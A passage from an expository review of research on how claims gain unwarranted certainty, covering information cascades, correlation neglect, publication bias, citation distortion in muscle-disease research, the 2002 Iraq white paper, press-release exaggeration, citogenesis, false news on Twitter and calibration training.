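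People may also copy others because they are rewarded for it. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added a version that paid people for agreeing with the others, as some real proceedings do. They observed substantial cascades in that version too, but this agreement needs a different interpretation, since people paid to conform have a reason to copy however weak the evidence is.

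Outside the urn experiments, the causes of copying are harder to separate. The earlier draft by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites research by Zhang (2010), in which patients turned down good kidneys for transplant because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so. It also describes an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), which ran several separate music markets where people could see which songs others had downloaded. A song's popularity in one market was only weakly related to its popularity in another. This fits the idea that a few early choices can decide which songs become popular, though people may simply enjoy listening to what others listen to.

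### Counting the same evidence twice

Enke and Zimmermann (2019) measured double counting directly in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. *Correlation neglect* means treating pieces of evidence as separate when they partly share a source. Participants estimated an unknown number. Four computers each gave an independent, equally good estimate of it, so the best answer was the average of the four. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw the first computer's estimate and three messages, each giving the average of that estimate and a different one of the other three.

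If the first computer gives 160 and the other three give 100, the best answer is 115. People in the second group see 160, 130, 130 and 130. They can recover the missing estimates, since a message of 130 that includes the 160 must also include a 100. If they just average the four numbers they see, they get 137.5, because the first computer's estimate has affected all four.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (corrected fully for the overlap) to 1 (ignored it). The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping messages, which in the example means an answer of about 130, and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the separate estimates. With larger rewards, the median for overlapping messages was almost the same, at 0.65, but it fell to zero in a simpler version of the task.

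Participants varied widely, and most had the mathematical ability to get the right answer. Their answers changed considerably when Enke and Zimmermann directed their attention to the overlap and the separate estimates behind it. So the mistake seems to come largely from failing to look for shared sources when a problem is moderately complicated. Enke and Zimmermann told participants exactly how the messages overlapped. Newspaper readers rarely have that information, so they must discover that two reports share a source before they can allow for it.

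Even readers who can see the shared source may ignore it. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil had people read sets of news articles, most of which agreed on a question such as whether a country's economy would improve. The articles that agreed relied on different primary sources in some sets and on the same one in others. Readers were about equally confident either way, even when they had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

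It is hard to calculate how much more readers should have trusted several economists than one economist cited by several reporters. The several economists may all have used the same government statistics, which would make them less independent than they look. Reporters who relied on the same economist may also have checked that economist's record, which is some evidence for the claim. But these complications would only reduce the difference, and readers who had just agreed that several sources are better evidence than one had little reason to ignore it entirely.

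### Who spoke first, and who was popular

Sources can also lose their independence when speakers hear one another. *Agenda setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (Richardson, Davis and Keil, 2025) describes an experiment by Xie and Hayes (2022) in which several people each drew a ball from an urn and named the colour they thought most common in it. Some participants saw these people announce their answers in turn, so that each could hear the earlier answers. Other participants received each answer privately. When everyone named the same colour, participants trusted the answers equally in both cases. When the researchers asked which arrangement was more informative, 35% to 40% of participants chose each one, and about a quarter saw no difference.

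In similar work by Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), participants did become more sceptical when all three speakers had looked at the same ball. People may notice shared evidence when it is that obvious, but miss it when one speaker has listened to another. In these experiments, listening also made little difference to how much confidence was justified. Balls pointed to the right urn 80% of the time, so by the reasoning of the cascade model, three people who agree justify about 94% confidence if they heard one another and 98% if they didn't.

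Richardson and colleagues suspected that people would be more alert if speakers had a social reason to conform. They described a team of five voting in turn on two designs for a model aeroplane. In their first experiment, participants learned that one team member privately preferred the yellow design, the other four preferred the blue, and the member who preferred yellow would vote first. When the description called this person very popular, 88 of 118 participants expected at least one teammate to switch to yellow, compared with 46 of 120 when it didn't mention popularity. But roughly three-quarters of each group thought that all four teammates would still privately believe in the blue design, and on average the participants themselves favoured it.

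In the second experiment, 246 people saw only the votes, which were all for yellow, and rated the designs on a 20-point scale from definitely blue to definitely yellow. Their average rating was 3.7 points to the yellow side of the midpoint when the first speaker was unnamed, and about 2.4 points when the first speaker was popular. They had worked out from the speaking order and the first speaker's status that the agreement might not be genuine, so they gave it less weight without dismissing it.

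When a third experiment put the dissenter last, participants expected the first four to vote for blue whether or not the dissenter was popular. This makes sense, since the first four could not defer to someone who hadn't spoken yet.

Richardson and colleagues describe their participants as diagnosing information cascades, but the participants mainly suspected that teammates would vote against their beliefs to please someone. The doctors in the cascade model aren't trying to please anyone. Each sincerely prescribes the drug that seems better, and the group still loses most of its evidence. The findings are therefore compatible with the earlier ones, because people are wary of agreement that looks like flattery but much less wary of agreement among honest people who have influenced one another.

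This may be less of a mistake than it seems. Richardson and colleagues point out that people often trust their own judgement more than the models recommend. If real people in Tara's position would usually have followed their own clues, their choices provide more evidence than copies do, and an observer who treats those choices as worthless will trust the group too little. Copying can even make a group more reliable if people defer to those who know most.

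### When only the successes appear in print

A false claim can look well supported even if every result that favours it is new and independent. In *Publication Bias and the Canonization of False Facts*, Nissen and colleagues (2016) modelled a community of scientists who test a claim repeatedly. In the model, journals publish positive results, which support the claim, but only some of the negative ones. Readers revise their belief after each published result until they are sure enough to accept the claim as fact or reject it.

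If an experiment supports a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time, a reader who takes published results at face value will multiply the odds that the claim is true by 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05) after a positive result and divide them by 4.75 (0.95 ÷ 0.20) after a negative one. Three positive results and no negative ones will raise that reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to 99.98%.

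A hundred such experiments on a false claim will produce about five positive results and 95 negative ones. A positive result counts for about 1.8 times as much as a negative one, so roughly nine negative results cancel the five positive ones. If journals publish fewer than about 9% of the negative results, readers' confidence in the false claim tends to grow as more experiments are done, and they will probably end up accepting it. Above that threshold they usually reject it, though a chance run of positive results can still mislead them.

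The threshold rises quickly if scientists try several analyses and report the one that gives a positive result. Suppose this raises the actual false-positive rate to 20%, while readers still assume it is 5%. A hundred experiments on a false claim would then give 20 positive results and 80 negative ones, and journals would have to publish about 45% of the negative ones to keep readers from gradually coming to believe the claim.

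The result depends on readers not correcting for unpublished negative results. A reader who knew what share went unpublished could give each positive result less weight and stay calibrated. Such readers are probably rare, given that people who had read only half the arguments about a school merger felt as well informed as those who had read them all. The model also keeps the publication rate fixed. Nissen and colleagues found that true and false claims become easier to tell apart if negative results get easier to publish as a claim nears acceptance. This could well happen, since a failed test of something everyone believes is news. Because nobody knows how many negative results go unpublished, researchers can't use the model to estimate how many accepted facts are false. Historians have to trace particular claims through the literature one at a time.

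### Arguments about deference in two online communities

Members of some communities have used these ideas to criticise their own groups. The short reference entry *Information Cascades* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, applies the term to people who update their beliefs based on one another's and may create "a self-reinforcing community opinion that does not necessarily reflect reality". This is broader than the economists' definition because nobody has to ignore a private clue, so it also covers groups that become too sure by counting the same evidence more than once.

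Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, have argued that when many people defer to others, the group counts the same evidence several times. They expect this to get worse when people choose whom to trust by how much others already trust that person. They also argue that people who intend to defer have less reason to gather information. Economists have reached a similar conclusion in models where gathering private clues takes money or effort. When people in these models can learn from others without spending either, they gather fewer clues themselves, and the group has less to learn from.

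Others on the forum reply that nobody can investigate everything, and that refusing to defer to doctors about masks would be foolish. One suggestion is to defer more readily when thousands of specialists agree and are confident than when a hundred disagree and are unsure. Another, from LessWrong, is to report one's own estimate separately from the consensus. A person might say, "My own model gives 25%, most people say 90%, and I weight them equally, so I say 57.5%." This keeps the person's private clue visible to others, which the doctors in the cascade failed to do.

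The people making these arguments rely on models and experience, and have not measured how many of their community's opinions are copied. LessWrong contributors have posted "How large is the harm from info-cascades?" as an open question, and some offered prizes for work on the subject because they didn't know how to estimate the harm.

Some evidence from forecasting suggests that copying is not always the main problem. Researchers who average many people's forecasts often get better results by moving the average closer to 0% or 100%. If ten forecasters each say 70% for separate reasons, their combined evidence justifies more than 70%, so the adjustment helps. If nine of them had copied the tenth, 70% would already be high enough, and the adjustment would make the group overconfident.

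## Records of conjectures that came to be treated as fact

Models show how a claim could come to be accepted as fact without much evidence, but researchers have to compare documents to find out whether this has happened to real claims. Scientific papers are the easiest to compare, because scientists cite their sources and a patient reader can trace a claim back to the original data.

### A protein in damaged muscle

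Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the claim that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, which then injures the fibres. β amyloid is a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles had stated the claim, many as likely or established, and it guided research and treatment trials.

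Greenberg, a neurologist, searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for every English-language paper that discussed whether the protein or its precursors were abnormally present in these patients' muscle. By October 2007 there were 242 such papers, linked by 675 citations. He recorded how each paper described the claim and which papers it cited in support.

He then compared ten papers that reported experiments on the question. Four supported the claim, but all four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. None of the four gave proper counts of affected fibres, and their chemical tests could not reliably distinguish β amyloid from its precursor.

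The other six papers weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories studied 35 patients in total. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands of fibres. Two more papers, from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, reported the precursor in regenerating muscle in every other disease the laboratory tested, which suggests that it is a sign of muscle repair rather than of this disease.

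Later authors cited these ten papers 214 times, and 94% of the citations went to the four supportive ones, an average of about 50 each, compared with about two for each of the others. The laboratory that had published both supportive and contrary papers never again cited any of its contrary ones, though its members cited other experiments on the protein 104 times. Nobody published a rebuttal of the contrary findings.

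Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains of papers that each cite the next. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, but supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The contrary view had 28 paths. Paths multiply quickly because papers cite reviews. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, they create 40 paths without anyone examining another muscle. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of all paths. A reader who treated each paper repeating the claim as a separate finding would count the same evidence repeatedly, as people did with overlapping estimates in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment.

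Some authors also misreported the papers they cited. In one of the six contrary papers, researchers had found no precursor protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation of the claim. The laboratory had also suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage, and cited this suggestion as support. Of the 37 citations Greenberg found for this claim about timing, nine were to papers that did not mention timing.

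The US National Institutes of Health released nine funded grant proposals that mentioned the claim, and eight contained the same kinds of distortion. One applicant justified a focus on β amyloid by stating that it accumulates early in the disease. The applicant cited two papers for this, but one had proposed it as a hypothesis and the other had called it likely, citing the first.

Greenberg tested how much the choice of citations mattered by building a simulated network in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the contrary evidence available at the time. Five of the six contrary papers then ranked among the most authoritative, alongside the supportive ones. This shows that selective citation was enough to create the imbalance in the network, though not that scientists would have changed their minds if they had read the contrary papers.

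Greenberg did no experiments to test whether the claim was true, and a badly cited claim can still be right. Scientists continued to argue about the order of events in the disease. For example, Benveniste, Stenzel and colleagues (2015) subtitled a paper on amyloid and inflammation "the inflammatory egg comes before the degenerative chicken". Greenberg also studied only one claim, so his results don't show how many medical beliefs have a similar history.

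The citations do not show whether the authors misjudged the evidence they had. Greenberg points out that many of them may not have known about the contrary experiments, because no review article mentioned them. Someone who relied on those reviews would have had good reason to believe the claim and no reason to suspect that evidence was missing. The authors who cited the paper that said "may" and reported its claim as fact are harder to excuse, but their citations do not show whether they were careless, overconfident or trying to win a grant.

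Greenberg suggests that the claim may have spread as an information cascade. Unlike the people in models of such cascades, most of these authors had no private evidence to ignore. He also notes that a positive finding leads to further papers that cite it, whereas scientists have little more to say about a failure to find something.

### From "we judge" to "Iraq has"

In October 2002, a week before the US Congress voted on the use of force in Iraq, the CIA published a white paper on Iraq's weapons. It appeared just after a classified National Intelligence Estimate, which gives the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. Investigators found no such weapons after the invasion, and the government released parts of the estimate, which let outsiders compare the two texts.

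Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) lists the differences between the classified intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons and the public white paper. The phrases "we judge" and "we assess" were missing from five key findings in the white paper. For example, the agencies had judged that Iraq possessed some biological agents, but the public version stated this as fact. The white paper also left out a box giving the agencies' confidence in their main judgements, including their low confidence that they could tell when Saddam Hussein would use his weapons. Where whole agencies had disagreed with a finding, the white paper attributed the finding to "most analysts".

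A US Senate committee later investigated the changes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the estimate put Iraq's chemical stockpile at probably between 100 and 500 metric tons, after a caveat that the agencies had "little specific information". The white paper gave the figure as "a few hundred metric tons" and left out the caveat.

Officials told the committee that they had removed "we judge" and "we assess" "purely for stylistic reasons", because they expected the public to read the white paper as the view of the whole government and "we" no longer seemed right. If so, the claims came to sound more certain without anyone becoming surer of them. As van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle argued about "I believe", a sentence without the hedge commits the speaker to more, whatever the reason for dropping it. Style doesn't explain the other changes as well. The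 phrase "little specific information" was also deleted, though it could have been kept without the word "we". Someone had also added that Iraq might use biological weapons "against the U.S. homeland", and the officials in charge could not say who.

Officials began drafting the white paper in May 2002, months before Congress asked for an estimate, and later merged the two, so the paper was not simply a careless summary of the estimate. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, compared the early draft with the final version and found that every change strengthened the case against Iraq. It concluded that the authors had worked like advocates. Officials who are building a case have a reason to leave out doubts on purpose, unlike the people who retold economic forecasts in Graeber's experiments, who left doubts out because they did not come to mind.

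The white paper did not always make Iraq seem more dangerous than the classified estimate did. The committee's vice chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, said that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards greater danger. But the Carnegie Endowment found several alarming statements that appeared only in the classified version, such as that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological weapons. Some of these may have been left out of the white paper to keep them secret.

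Carnegie's own comparison also left out a caveat. It quotes the white paper as stating that Iraq "has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents" and calls this unequivocal. In the fuller text printed by the Los Angeles Times, the sentence continues "probably including mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX". The "probably" applies to which agents Iraq was making, so the white paper was still firmer than the estimate that production had begun.

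The missing caveats were only part of the problem, because the classified estimate was already too certain. Both versions stated outright that Baghdad had chemical and biological weapons. *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the Senate committee concluded the agencies had enough information to suspect this but not to state it as fact. Analysts had inferred that the chemical stockpile was growing, partly because tanker trucks had been seen at suspected weapons sites, but the trucks could have been there to decontaminate spilled chemicals or put out fires. The committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had banned weapons, which led analysts to treat ambiguous evidence as proof and play down contrary evidence.

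Certainty may have risen inside the agencies too. Gompert, Binnendijk and Lin (2014) wrote *Blinders, blunders, and wars*, a book from the research organisation RAND on how governments blunder into conflicts. In a passage quoted by Business Insider, RAND reported that as the draft went up the chain of command, qualifiers disappeared and officials treated the conclusions "increasingly definitively". So the claim seems to have gained certainty at least three times: when analysts interpreted the evidence, when their superiors reviewed the draft, and when officials prepared a public version.

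The caveats might not have prevented the war. Vice President Dick Cheney had said publicly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons before the estimate was complete. About two weeks before the invasion, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, so the governments that invaded had heard at least some of the doubts.

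### University press releases

Researchers chose to study the muscle disease and the Iraq estimate because they already had reason to think something was wrong. To learn how common exaggeration is, they need a sample not chosen for its mistakes. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compares 462 press releases about health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the scientific papers they described and the 668 news stories that followed.

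The researchers looked for three kinds of exaggeration in press releases: giving readers more direct advice than the paper did, applying results from animals or cells to people, and making a correlation sound more like a cause. They scored causal language on a scale from "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates", through "might increase" and "can increase", to "drinking wine increases cancer risk". Removing a single word such as "might" can therefore move a sentence several steps up the scale.

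| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the press release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation made to sound causal | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal or cell results applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

(Each row covers only the studies that could be exaggerated in that way.)

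These figures imply that roughly 70% to 85% of exaggerated science news stories, depending on the kind of exaggeration, followed a press release that had already exaggerated. People often blame journalists for these stories. Some papers' results may be easy for anyone to overstate, in which case the press release would not be the cause. But journalists rely heavily on press releases, so many of them probably repeated what the universities had told them.

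The people responsible for the exaggeration often knew the evidence well. Universities usually ask scientists to approve press releases about their work. In a small preliminary survey, Sumner and colleagues found that a surprising number of scientists admitted their own press releases went further than they thought the science justified. These scientists had knowingly let the exaggeration through rather than being overconfident themselves, and readers couldn't tell their press releases from those of scientists who believed what theirs said.

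Scientists and press officers may fear that journalists will ignore a cautious press release. In each of the three comparisons, exaggerated press releases were about seven percentage points more likely to lead to a news story (57% against 50% for causal claims, for example). Differences of that size could easily be due to chance, though the data are also consistent with an advantage of 20 points or more. Press releases with a caveat about causes got into the news more often than those without one, 69% against 51%, but few press releases included such a caveat. Press officers may also have felt free to add caveats when a study was interesting enough to attract journalists anyway.

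Sumner and his colleagues measured exaggeration by comparing claims with the scientific paper, which they treated as accurate. Some papers are themselves exaggerated, which would make the true amount of exaggeration higher than the study measured, and a few may be too cautious, which would make it lower. Each of these kinds of exaggeration was absent from most press releases, so a university can publicize a claim and keep its qualifications.

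### Sources that had copied Wikipedia

Sometimes a claim starts with no evidence and later acquires a source. In July 2008, Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student in New York, edited the Wikipedia article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say it was also known as a Brazilian aardvark. He and his brother had mistaken some coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil, and he made up the name as a joke. The blog post *Proof that Wikipedia still needs to be taken with a grain of salt* (2014) reproduces the opening of the New Yorker article in which Breves told the story.

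The made-up name "Brazilian aardvark", for the coati, stayed on Wikipedia for six years. Wikipedia's later article about the hoax, *Brazilian aardvark*, records that hundreds of websites copied the name, as did several newspapers and some books from university presses. According to the New Yorker, Wikipedia's article on coatis eventually cited a 2010 newspaper story as evidence for the name. A reader who checked the footnote would have found the name in a respectable newspaper, which had taken it from Wikipedia. The cartoonist Randall Munroe called this kind of circular sourcing "citogenesis".

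Breves's joke is an unusually clear case because he confessed and Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every edit. Without the confession and the edit history, an investigator would have had to show that no earlier source used the name. Nobody had to be overconfident for the loop to form. A journalist who wants a nickname for a coati has little reason to doubt an encyclopaedia, and little depends on the answer. Each writer sensibly saved a little effort, but this made the next writer's check less useful.

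A nickname can become true if enough people use it, but a claim about history can't. The BBC's *Alan MacMasters* reports that a prankster spent more than a decade spreading the story that a Scottish scientist of that name had invented the electric toaster. The story fooled newspapers, teachers and officials until a 15-year-old pupil in Kent, who read Wikipedia when he was bored in class, spotted a problem that everyone else had missed. Thousands of people could have looked as closely, but a claim seems to need no checking when many others have repeated it.

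### True and false news on Twitter

Social platforms record when each person shares a post and whom they got it from, so researchers can compare thousands of claims at once. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, studied about 126,000 cascades of tweets that spread rumours between 2006 and 2017. A cascade here means an original tweet and all its retweets, whether or not anyone disregarded their own evidence to copy others. Six fact-checking organisations had judged the rumours true or false.

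False rumours spread further and faster than true ones. True rumours rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the most widely spread 1% of false ones often reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True rumours also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts spread both at about the same rate, so human users caused the difference. False rumours were also more novel, and people replied to them with more surprise and disgust.

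These results don't show that false news in general spreads better than true news. Fact-checkers mostly investigate claims that have already attracted attention and that someone doubts, and they seldom check ordinary true reports, such as election results. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second sample that fact-checkers had not selected, which makes this selection less of a worry, but they still studied contested rumours rather than everything people read.

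False rumours also reached more people through longer chains of retweets. The chains were longer mostly because the cascades were bigger, not because false rumours spread in a different way. Big cascades tend to have longer chains whatever they are about. In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, Juul and Ugander (2021) compared true and false cascades with the same number of retweets and found that the differences in shape largely disappeared.

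A false rumour that is only slightly more likely to be passed on at each step may spread much further than a true one, even if people pass on both kinds in the same way. Suppose each tweet or retweet of a true rumour leads to 0.90 further retweets on average. The expected size of the cascade, counting the original tweet, is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.90), or 10. If the figure for a false rumour is 0.95, the expected size doubles to 20.

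Juul and Ugander's result doesn't overturn the main finding, because false rumours still had larger cascades. But it limits what the shape of a cascade can show. Two rumours could produce the same pattern of retweets even if people shared one because they were certain of it and the other because it was funny.

### When Reddit users ask for evidence

Records of online discussions can also show when someone first asks for evidence. *When Visibility Outpaces Verification* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines two Reddit forums about AI agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks for their users. Users of r/moltbook mostly speculated about what agents could do, while those of r/openclaw mostly discussed how to run them. The researchers searched the comments on 865 posts from January and early February 2026 for web links and words such as "source", "evidence" and "I checked". They classed the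 top-scoring quarter of posts in each forum as highly visible.

According to the paper's summary, highly visible discussions had "significantly delayed or entirely absent" signs of verification. The delay appears in the results, but popular discussions were more likely than others to contain a request for evidence or an offer of it. In r/moltbook, 33% of popular discussions did, compared with 16% of the others, and in r/openclaw, 54% did, compared with 35%.

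When a comment about evidence appeared in r/moltbook, it took a median of just over four hours in popular discussions and about 20 minutes in the rest. Shi and DiFranzo suggest that people see a popular post and assume that others have already checked it. If so, they are using a kind of confidence heuristic, but judging by the post's score instead of the speaker's tone. However, popular discussions also stay active for longer, which leaves time for late comments, whereas a discussion that ends after half an hour can only contain early ones. This would make the typical delay longer in popular discussions even if their readers were just as sceptical.

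A fairer comparison also counts the discussions in which nobody mentioned evidence. Shi and DiFranzo's percentages imply that about 9% of popular discussions in r/moltbook and 12% of the others had a comment about evidence within an hour, a difference that chance could explain. The popular discussions were ahead by 19% to 14% after six hours and by 27% to 15% after a day. These figures show little sign that popularity kept people from asking about evidence.

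The other forum, r/openclaw, gives even less reason to think so. The median delay there was 0.00 hours, or less than 20 seconds, for both popular and unpopular posts. Nobody reads a post, doubts it and types a reply that quickly, so many of these comments were probably automatic messages containing a link.

The study also deals with popularity on a very small scale. A post counted as highly visible in r/openclaw if its score was 3 or more, and in r/moltbook if it was above about 5. Shi and DiFranzo measured scores at the end of the period, so they don't know how popular a post looked when someone first asked for evidence. They stress that their results are descriptive and that they did not measure what readers believed.

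### Do people share false claims because they are too sure?

A retweet, a footnote or a press release shows that someone passed on a claim, but not how sure they were of it. To find that out, researchers have to ask the people who shared it.

*Overconfidence in news judgments is associated with false news susceptibility* (Lyons et al., 2021) reports a survey of about 8,300 Americans, who judged whether headlines were accurate and then estimated how well they could recognise false news compared with other people. About three in four overrated themselves, and across the whole sample self-ratings were 22 percentile points too high on average. Those who overrated themselves most were more likely to visit untrustworthy websites, according to records of their browsing. They were also more willing to like or share false headlines, especially ones that suited their politics.

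This is the most direct evidence that overconfidence and the spread of false claims go together, and the browsing records make it stronger than a survey alone would be. But the study measured overplacement, not whether people were too sure of any particular headline. The measure also partly reflects ability, as do others that subtract people's actual scores from their estimates. People who are bad at recognising false news probably share more of it, so some of the association may come from lack of skill.

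*Overconfidently conspiratorial* (Pennycook, Binnendyk and Rand, 2025) measured overconfidence with tests of numeracy and perception unrelated to the news, and took people's actual scores into account. In eight studies of 4,181 Americans, people who overrated their performance were more likely to believe false conspiracy theories. Believers also thought they were in the majority 93% of the time, although a majority actually accepted the theory in only 12% of cases.

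That result suggests that some people are both generally too sure of themselves and readier to accept false claims. It doesn't show which comes first, or whether a third trait causes both. Believing a conspiracy theory is also different from sharing it. Someone who thinks everyone already agrees might see no need to share it, or might feel safer doing so.

Other researchers think many people share false news because they never consider whether it is true. In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) showed people a mix of true and false headlines. They asked one group whether each headline was accurate and another whether they would share it. The first group was 56 percentage points more likely to rate true headlines as accurate than false ones, but the second was only 6 points more likely to say they would share true headlines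 than false ones. Whether a headline suited people's politics affected sharing more than whether it was true.

In a further experiment, researchers estimated how much each cause contributed to the sharing of false headlines. One group just decided which headlines to share, and another had to judge each headline's accuracy first. The second group shared about half as many false headlines, so the researchers attributed 51% of the sharing of false headlines to inattention. In another 33% of cases, people shared headlines they had mistakenly judged accurate, and in the remaining 16% they shared headlines they had judged inaccurate.

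If overconfidence leads people to share false news, it should do so mainly in the 33%, where people had thought about a false headline and believed it. Some of them may have thought the headline was only slightly more likely to be true than false, which would be an error but not overconfidence. The 51% could be too high, because some people who have just called a headline false may be too embarrassed to tell a researcher that they would share it. Participants were also only saying what they would share, and had no audience to impress. People who share without thinking may still have a vague impression that the headline is true, which repeated exposure can create, so inattention and false certainty can overlap.

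Political hostility gives people another reason to share false news. *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing on Twitter* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) combined a survey of more than 2,000 American Twitter users with records of their posts. Those who reported hating their political opponents were the most likely to share false political news, and they favoured stories that made the other side look bad. They chose true stories in much the same way. For such a person, a story's usefulness against an opponent may matter more than its truth, and a warning about overconfidence would not address that motive.

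People also share claims they doubt, because the claims would be interesting if true. Altay, de Araujo and Mercier (2022), in *If This account is True, It is Most Enormously Wonderful*, asked people to rate news stories on accuracy and on how interesting they would be if true. People rated false stories as less accurate but more interesting if true, and they were more willing to share stories that seemed accurate or would be interesting if true. Someone who sends a friend an astonishing headline and asks "Can this be right?" has judged the evidence sensibly, but if the friend passes on the headline without the question, the next reader won't know that the first sender doubted it.

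These explanations overlap, and most of the studies measured only one or two of them. A partisan may be overconfident about a story because it flatters their side, and may pay less attention to its accuracy for the same reason. To separate the causes, researchers would have to ask the same people how sure they were of each claim, whether they had thought about its accuracy, and what they wanted to achieve by sharing it, then change one of these at a time and record what people actually posted.

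The average survey respondent may also be the wrong person to study. In *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019) followed about 16,000 registered voters and found that 0.1% of them, roughly 16 people, accounted for about 80% of the links to fake news sources. A survey of a few thousand people would include only a handful like them. If most false news starts with so few accounts, the reasons typical users give for sharing a headline may explain who passes it along but not how it reached them.

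## Trials of ways to keep certainty in line with evidence

Researchers have tested remedies for use when people decide how sure to be, when they tell others, and when listeners decide what to believe or pass on. Some make people doubt everything a little more. Others help people identify the claims that deserve doubt, which is more useful but harder to achieve.

### Lower confidence and better discrimination

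Suppose someone answers 100 questions, says they are 90% sure each time, and gets 70 right. Saying 70% every time would correct their overconfidence and make them perfectly calibrated, but a listener still couldn't tell which 30 answers were wrong.

A better judge of the same answers might notice that 50 were well founded and 50 were guesses. They could say 90% for the well-founded answers and get 45 right, and say 50% for the guesses and get 25 right. Psychologists call this ability to separate true claims from false ones *discrimination*, or *resolution*. On the Brier score, where lower is better, saying 90% every time scores 0.25, saying 70% every time scores 0.21, and saying 90% for one group and 50% for the other scores 0.17.

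A trial that reports only a fall in overconfidence can't show whether people got better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Trials about sharing news have the same problem, because someone who shares fewer false stories may just be sharing fewer stories of any kind.

### Training people to judge their own confidence

Friedman's two-minute warning to security officials worked mostly by making them more cautious, and a much longer course seems to have worked the same way. Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial online course on 70 Canadian analysts. The course takes three to four hours and includes six practice tests with feedback. It also teaches people to check their confidence by imagining a choice between winning $1,000 if their answer is right and winning $1,000 on a spin of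 a wheel, where the chance of winning equals their stated confidence. Anyone who says 90% but would rather spin the wheel should lower the figure.

The analysts answered questions about city populations about a week before the course and again about two days after it. Their average overconfidence across all the questions fell from 21 percentage points to one. This average overstates the improvement because it combines two tasks on which they made opposite mistakes. When they gave ranges they were 90% sure contained the answer, the ranges were too narrow at first, but many more contained it after the course. On true-or-false questions, they were already underconfident, and the course made them more so.

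The course would have looked highly effective if Kelly and Mandel had used only the range questions, and harmful if they had used only the true-or-false questions. Analysts who improved more on one task did not tend to improve more on the other. The researchers conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence. The course would encourage that, since it repeatedly warns about overconfidence and has people imagine that their answer is wrong and explain why. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so practice may account for some of the change, and a test two days later gives little evidence of how long the effect lasts.

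*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger and better-controlled trial from the Good Judgment Project. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made nearly 500,000 forecasts about world affairs, such as who would win Taiwan's presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and gave some of them an hour of training. The training warned against overconfidence, encouraged people to ask how often similar events had happened before, and included a quiz with feedback on their confidence.

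| Group | Average confidence | Forecasts that were right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Training halved overconfidence among people who worked alone. About two-thirds of that reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from being right more often. Team members were less overconfident than people working alone because they were right about two percentage points more often, even though they were also slightly more confident. Caution alone can't produce that gain in accuracy, though the gain doesn't mean they knew which of their forecasts were wrong. The further benefit of training within teams could have been due to chance.

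None of the four groups learned to avoid complete certainty. Forecasts made with 100% confidence came true 84% of the time, less often than those made with 95% confidence, which came true 90% of the time.

The benefits of training lasted through each forecasting year, about nine months. Every forecaster received regular accuracy scores, so the trial couldn't measure how much the scores helped. Forecasters with three years' experience were about as well calibrated as those with one, which suggests that more scores of the same kind added little.

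The evidence on whether training carries over to new subjects is mixed. The forecasters practised on quiz questions and then forecast elections, wars and currency crises, so their learning carried over to other subjects. The analysts also practised on general knowledge before their test on city populations, but they became too cautious on one kind of question. Moore and colleagues describe two older trials, one with 22 practice sessions of an hour each, in which the benefits faded and did not carry over well to other tasks. The forecasters were highly educated volunteers, and many spent several hours a week on their forecasts, so an hour's training might do less for people who make predictions only occasionally.

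### Spelling out every outcome

Forecasters in the tournament had to give a probability for each possible outcome, which Moore and colleagues thought would improve calibration. They couldn't test this because every forecaster did it. The method is similar to asking people to list reasons against their answer, which had reduced overconfidence in Koriat's experiments. Earlier researchers had found that people who divided 100% among all possible outcomes seemed less overconfident than people who gave a range.

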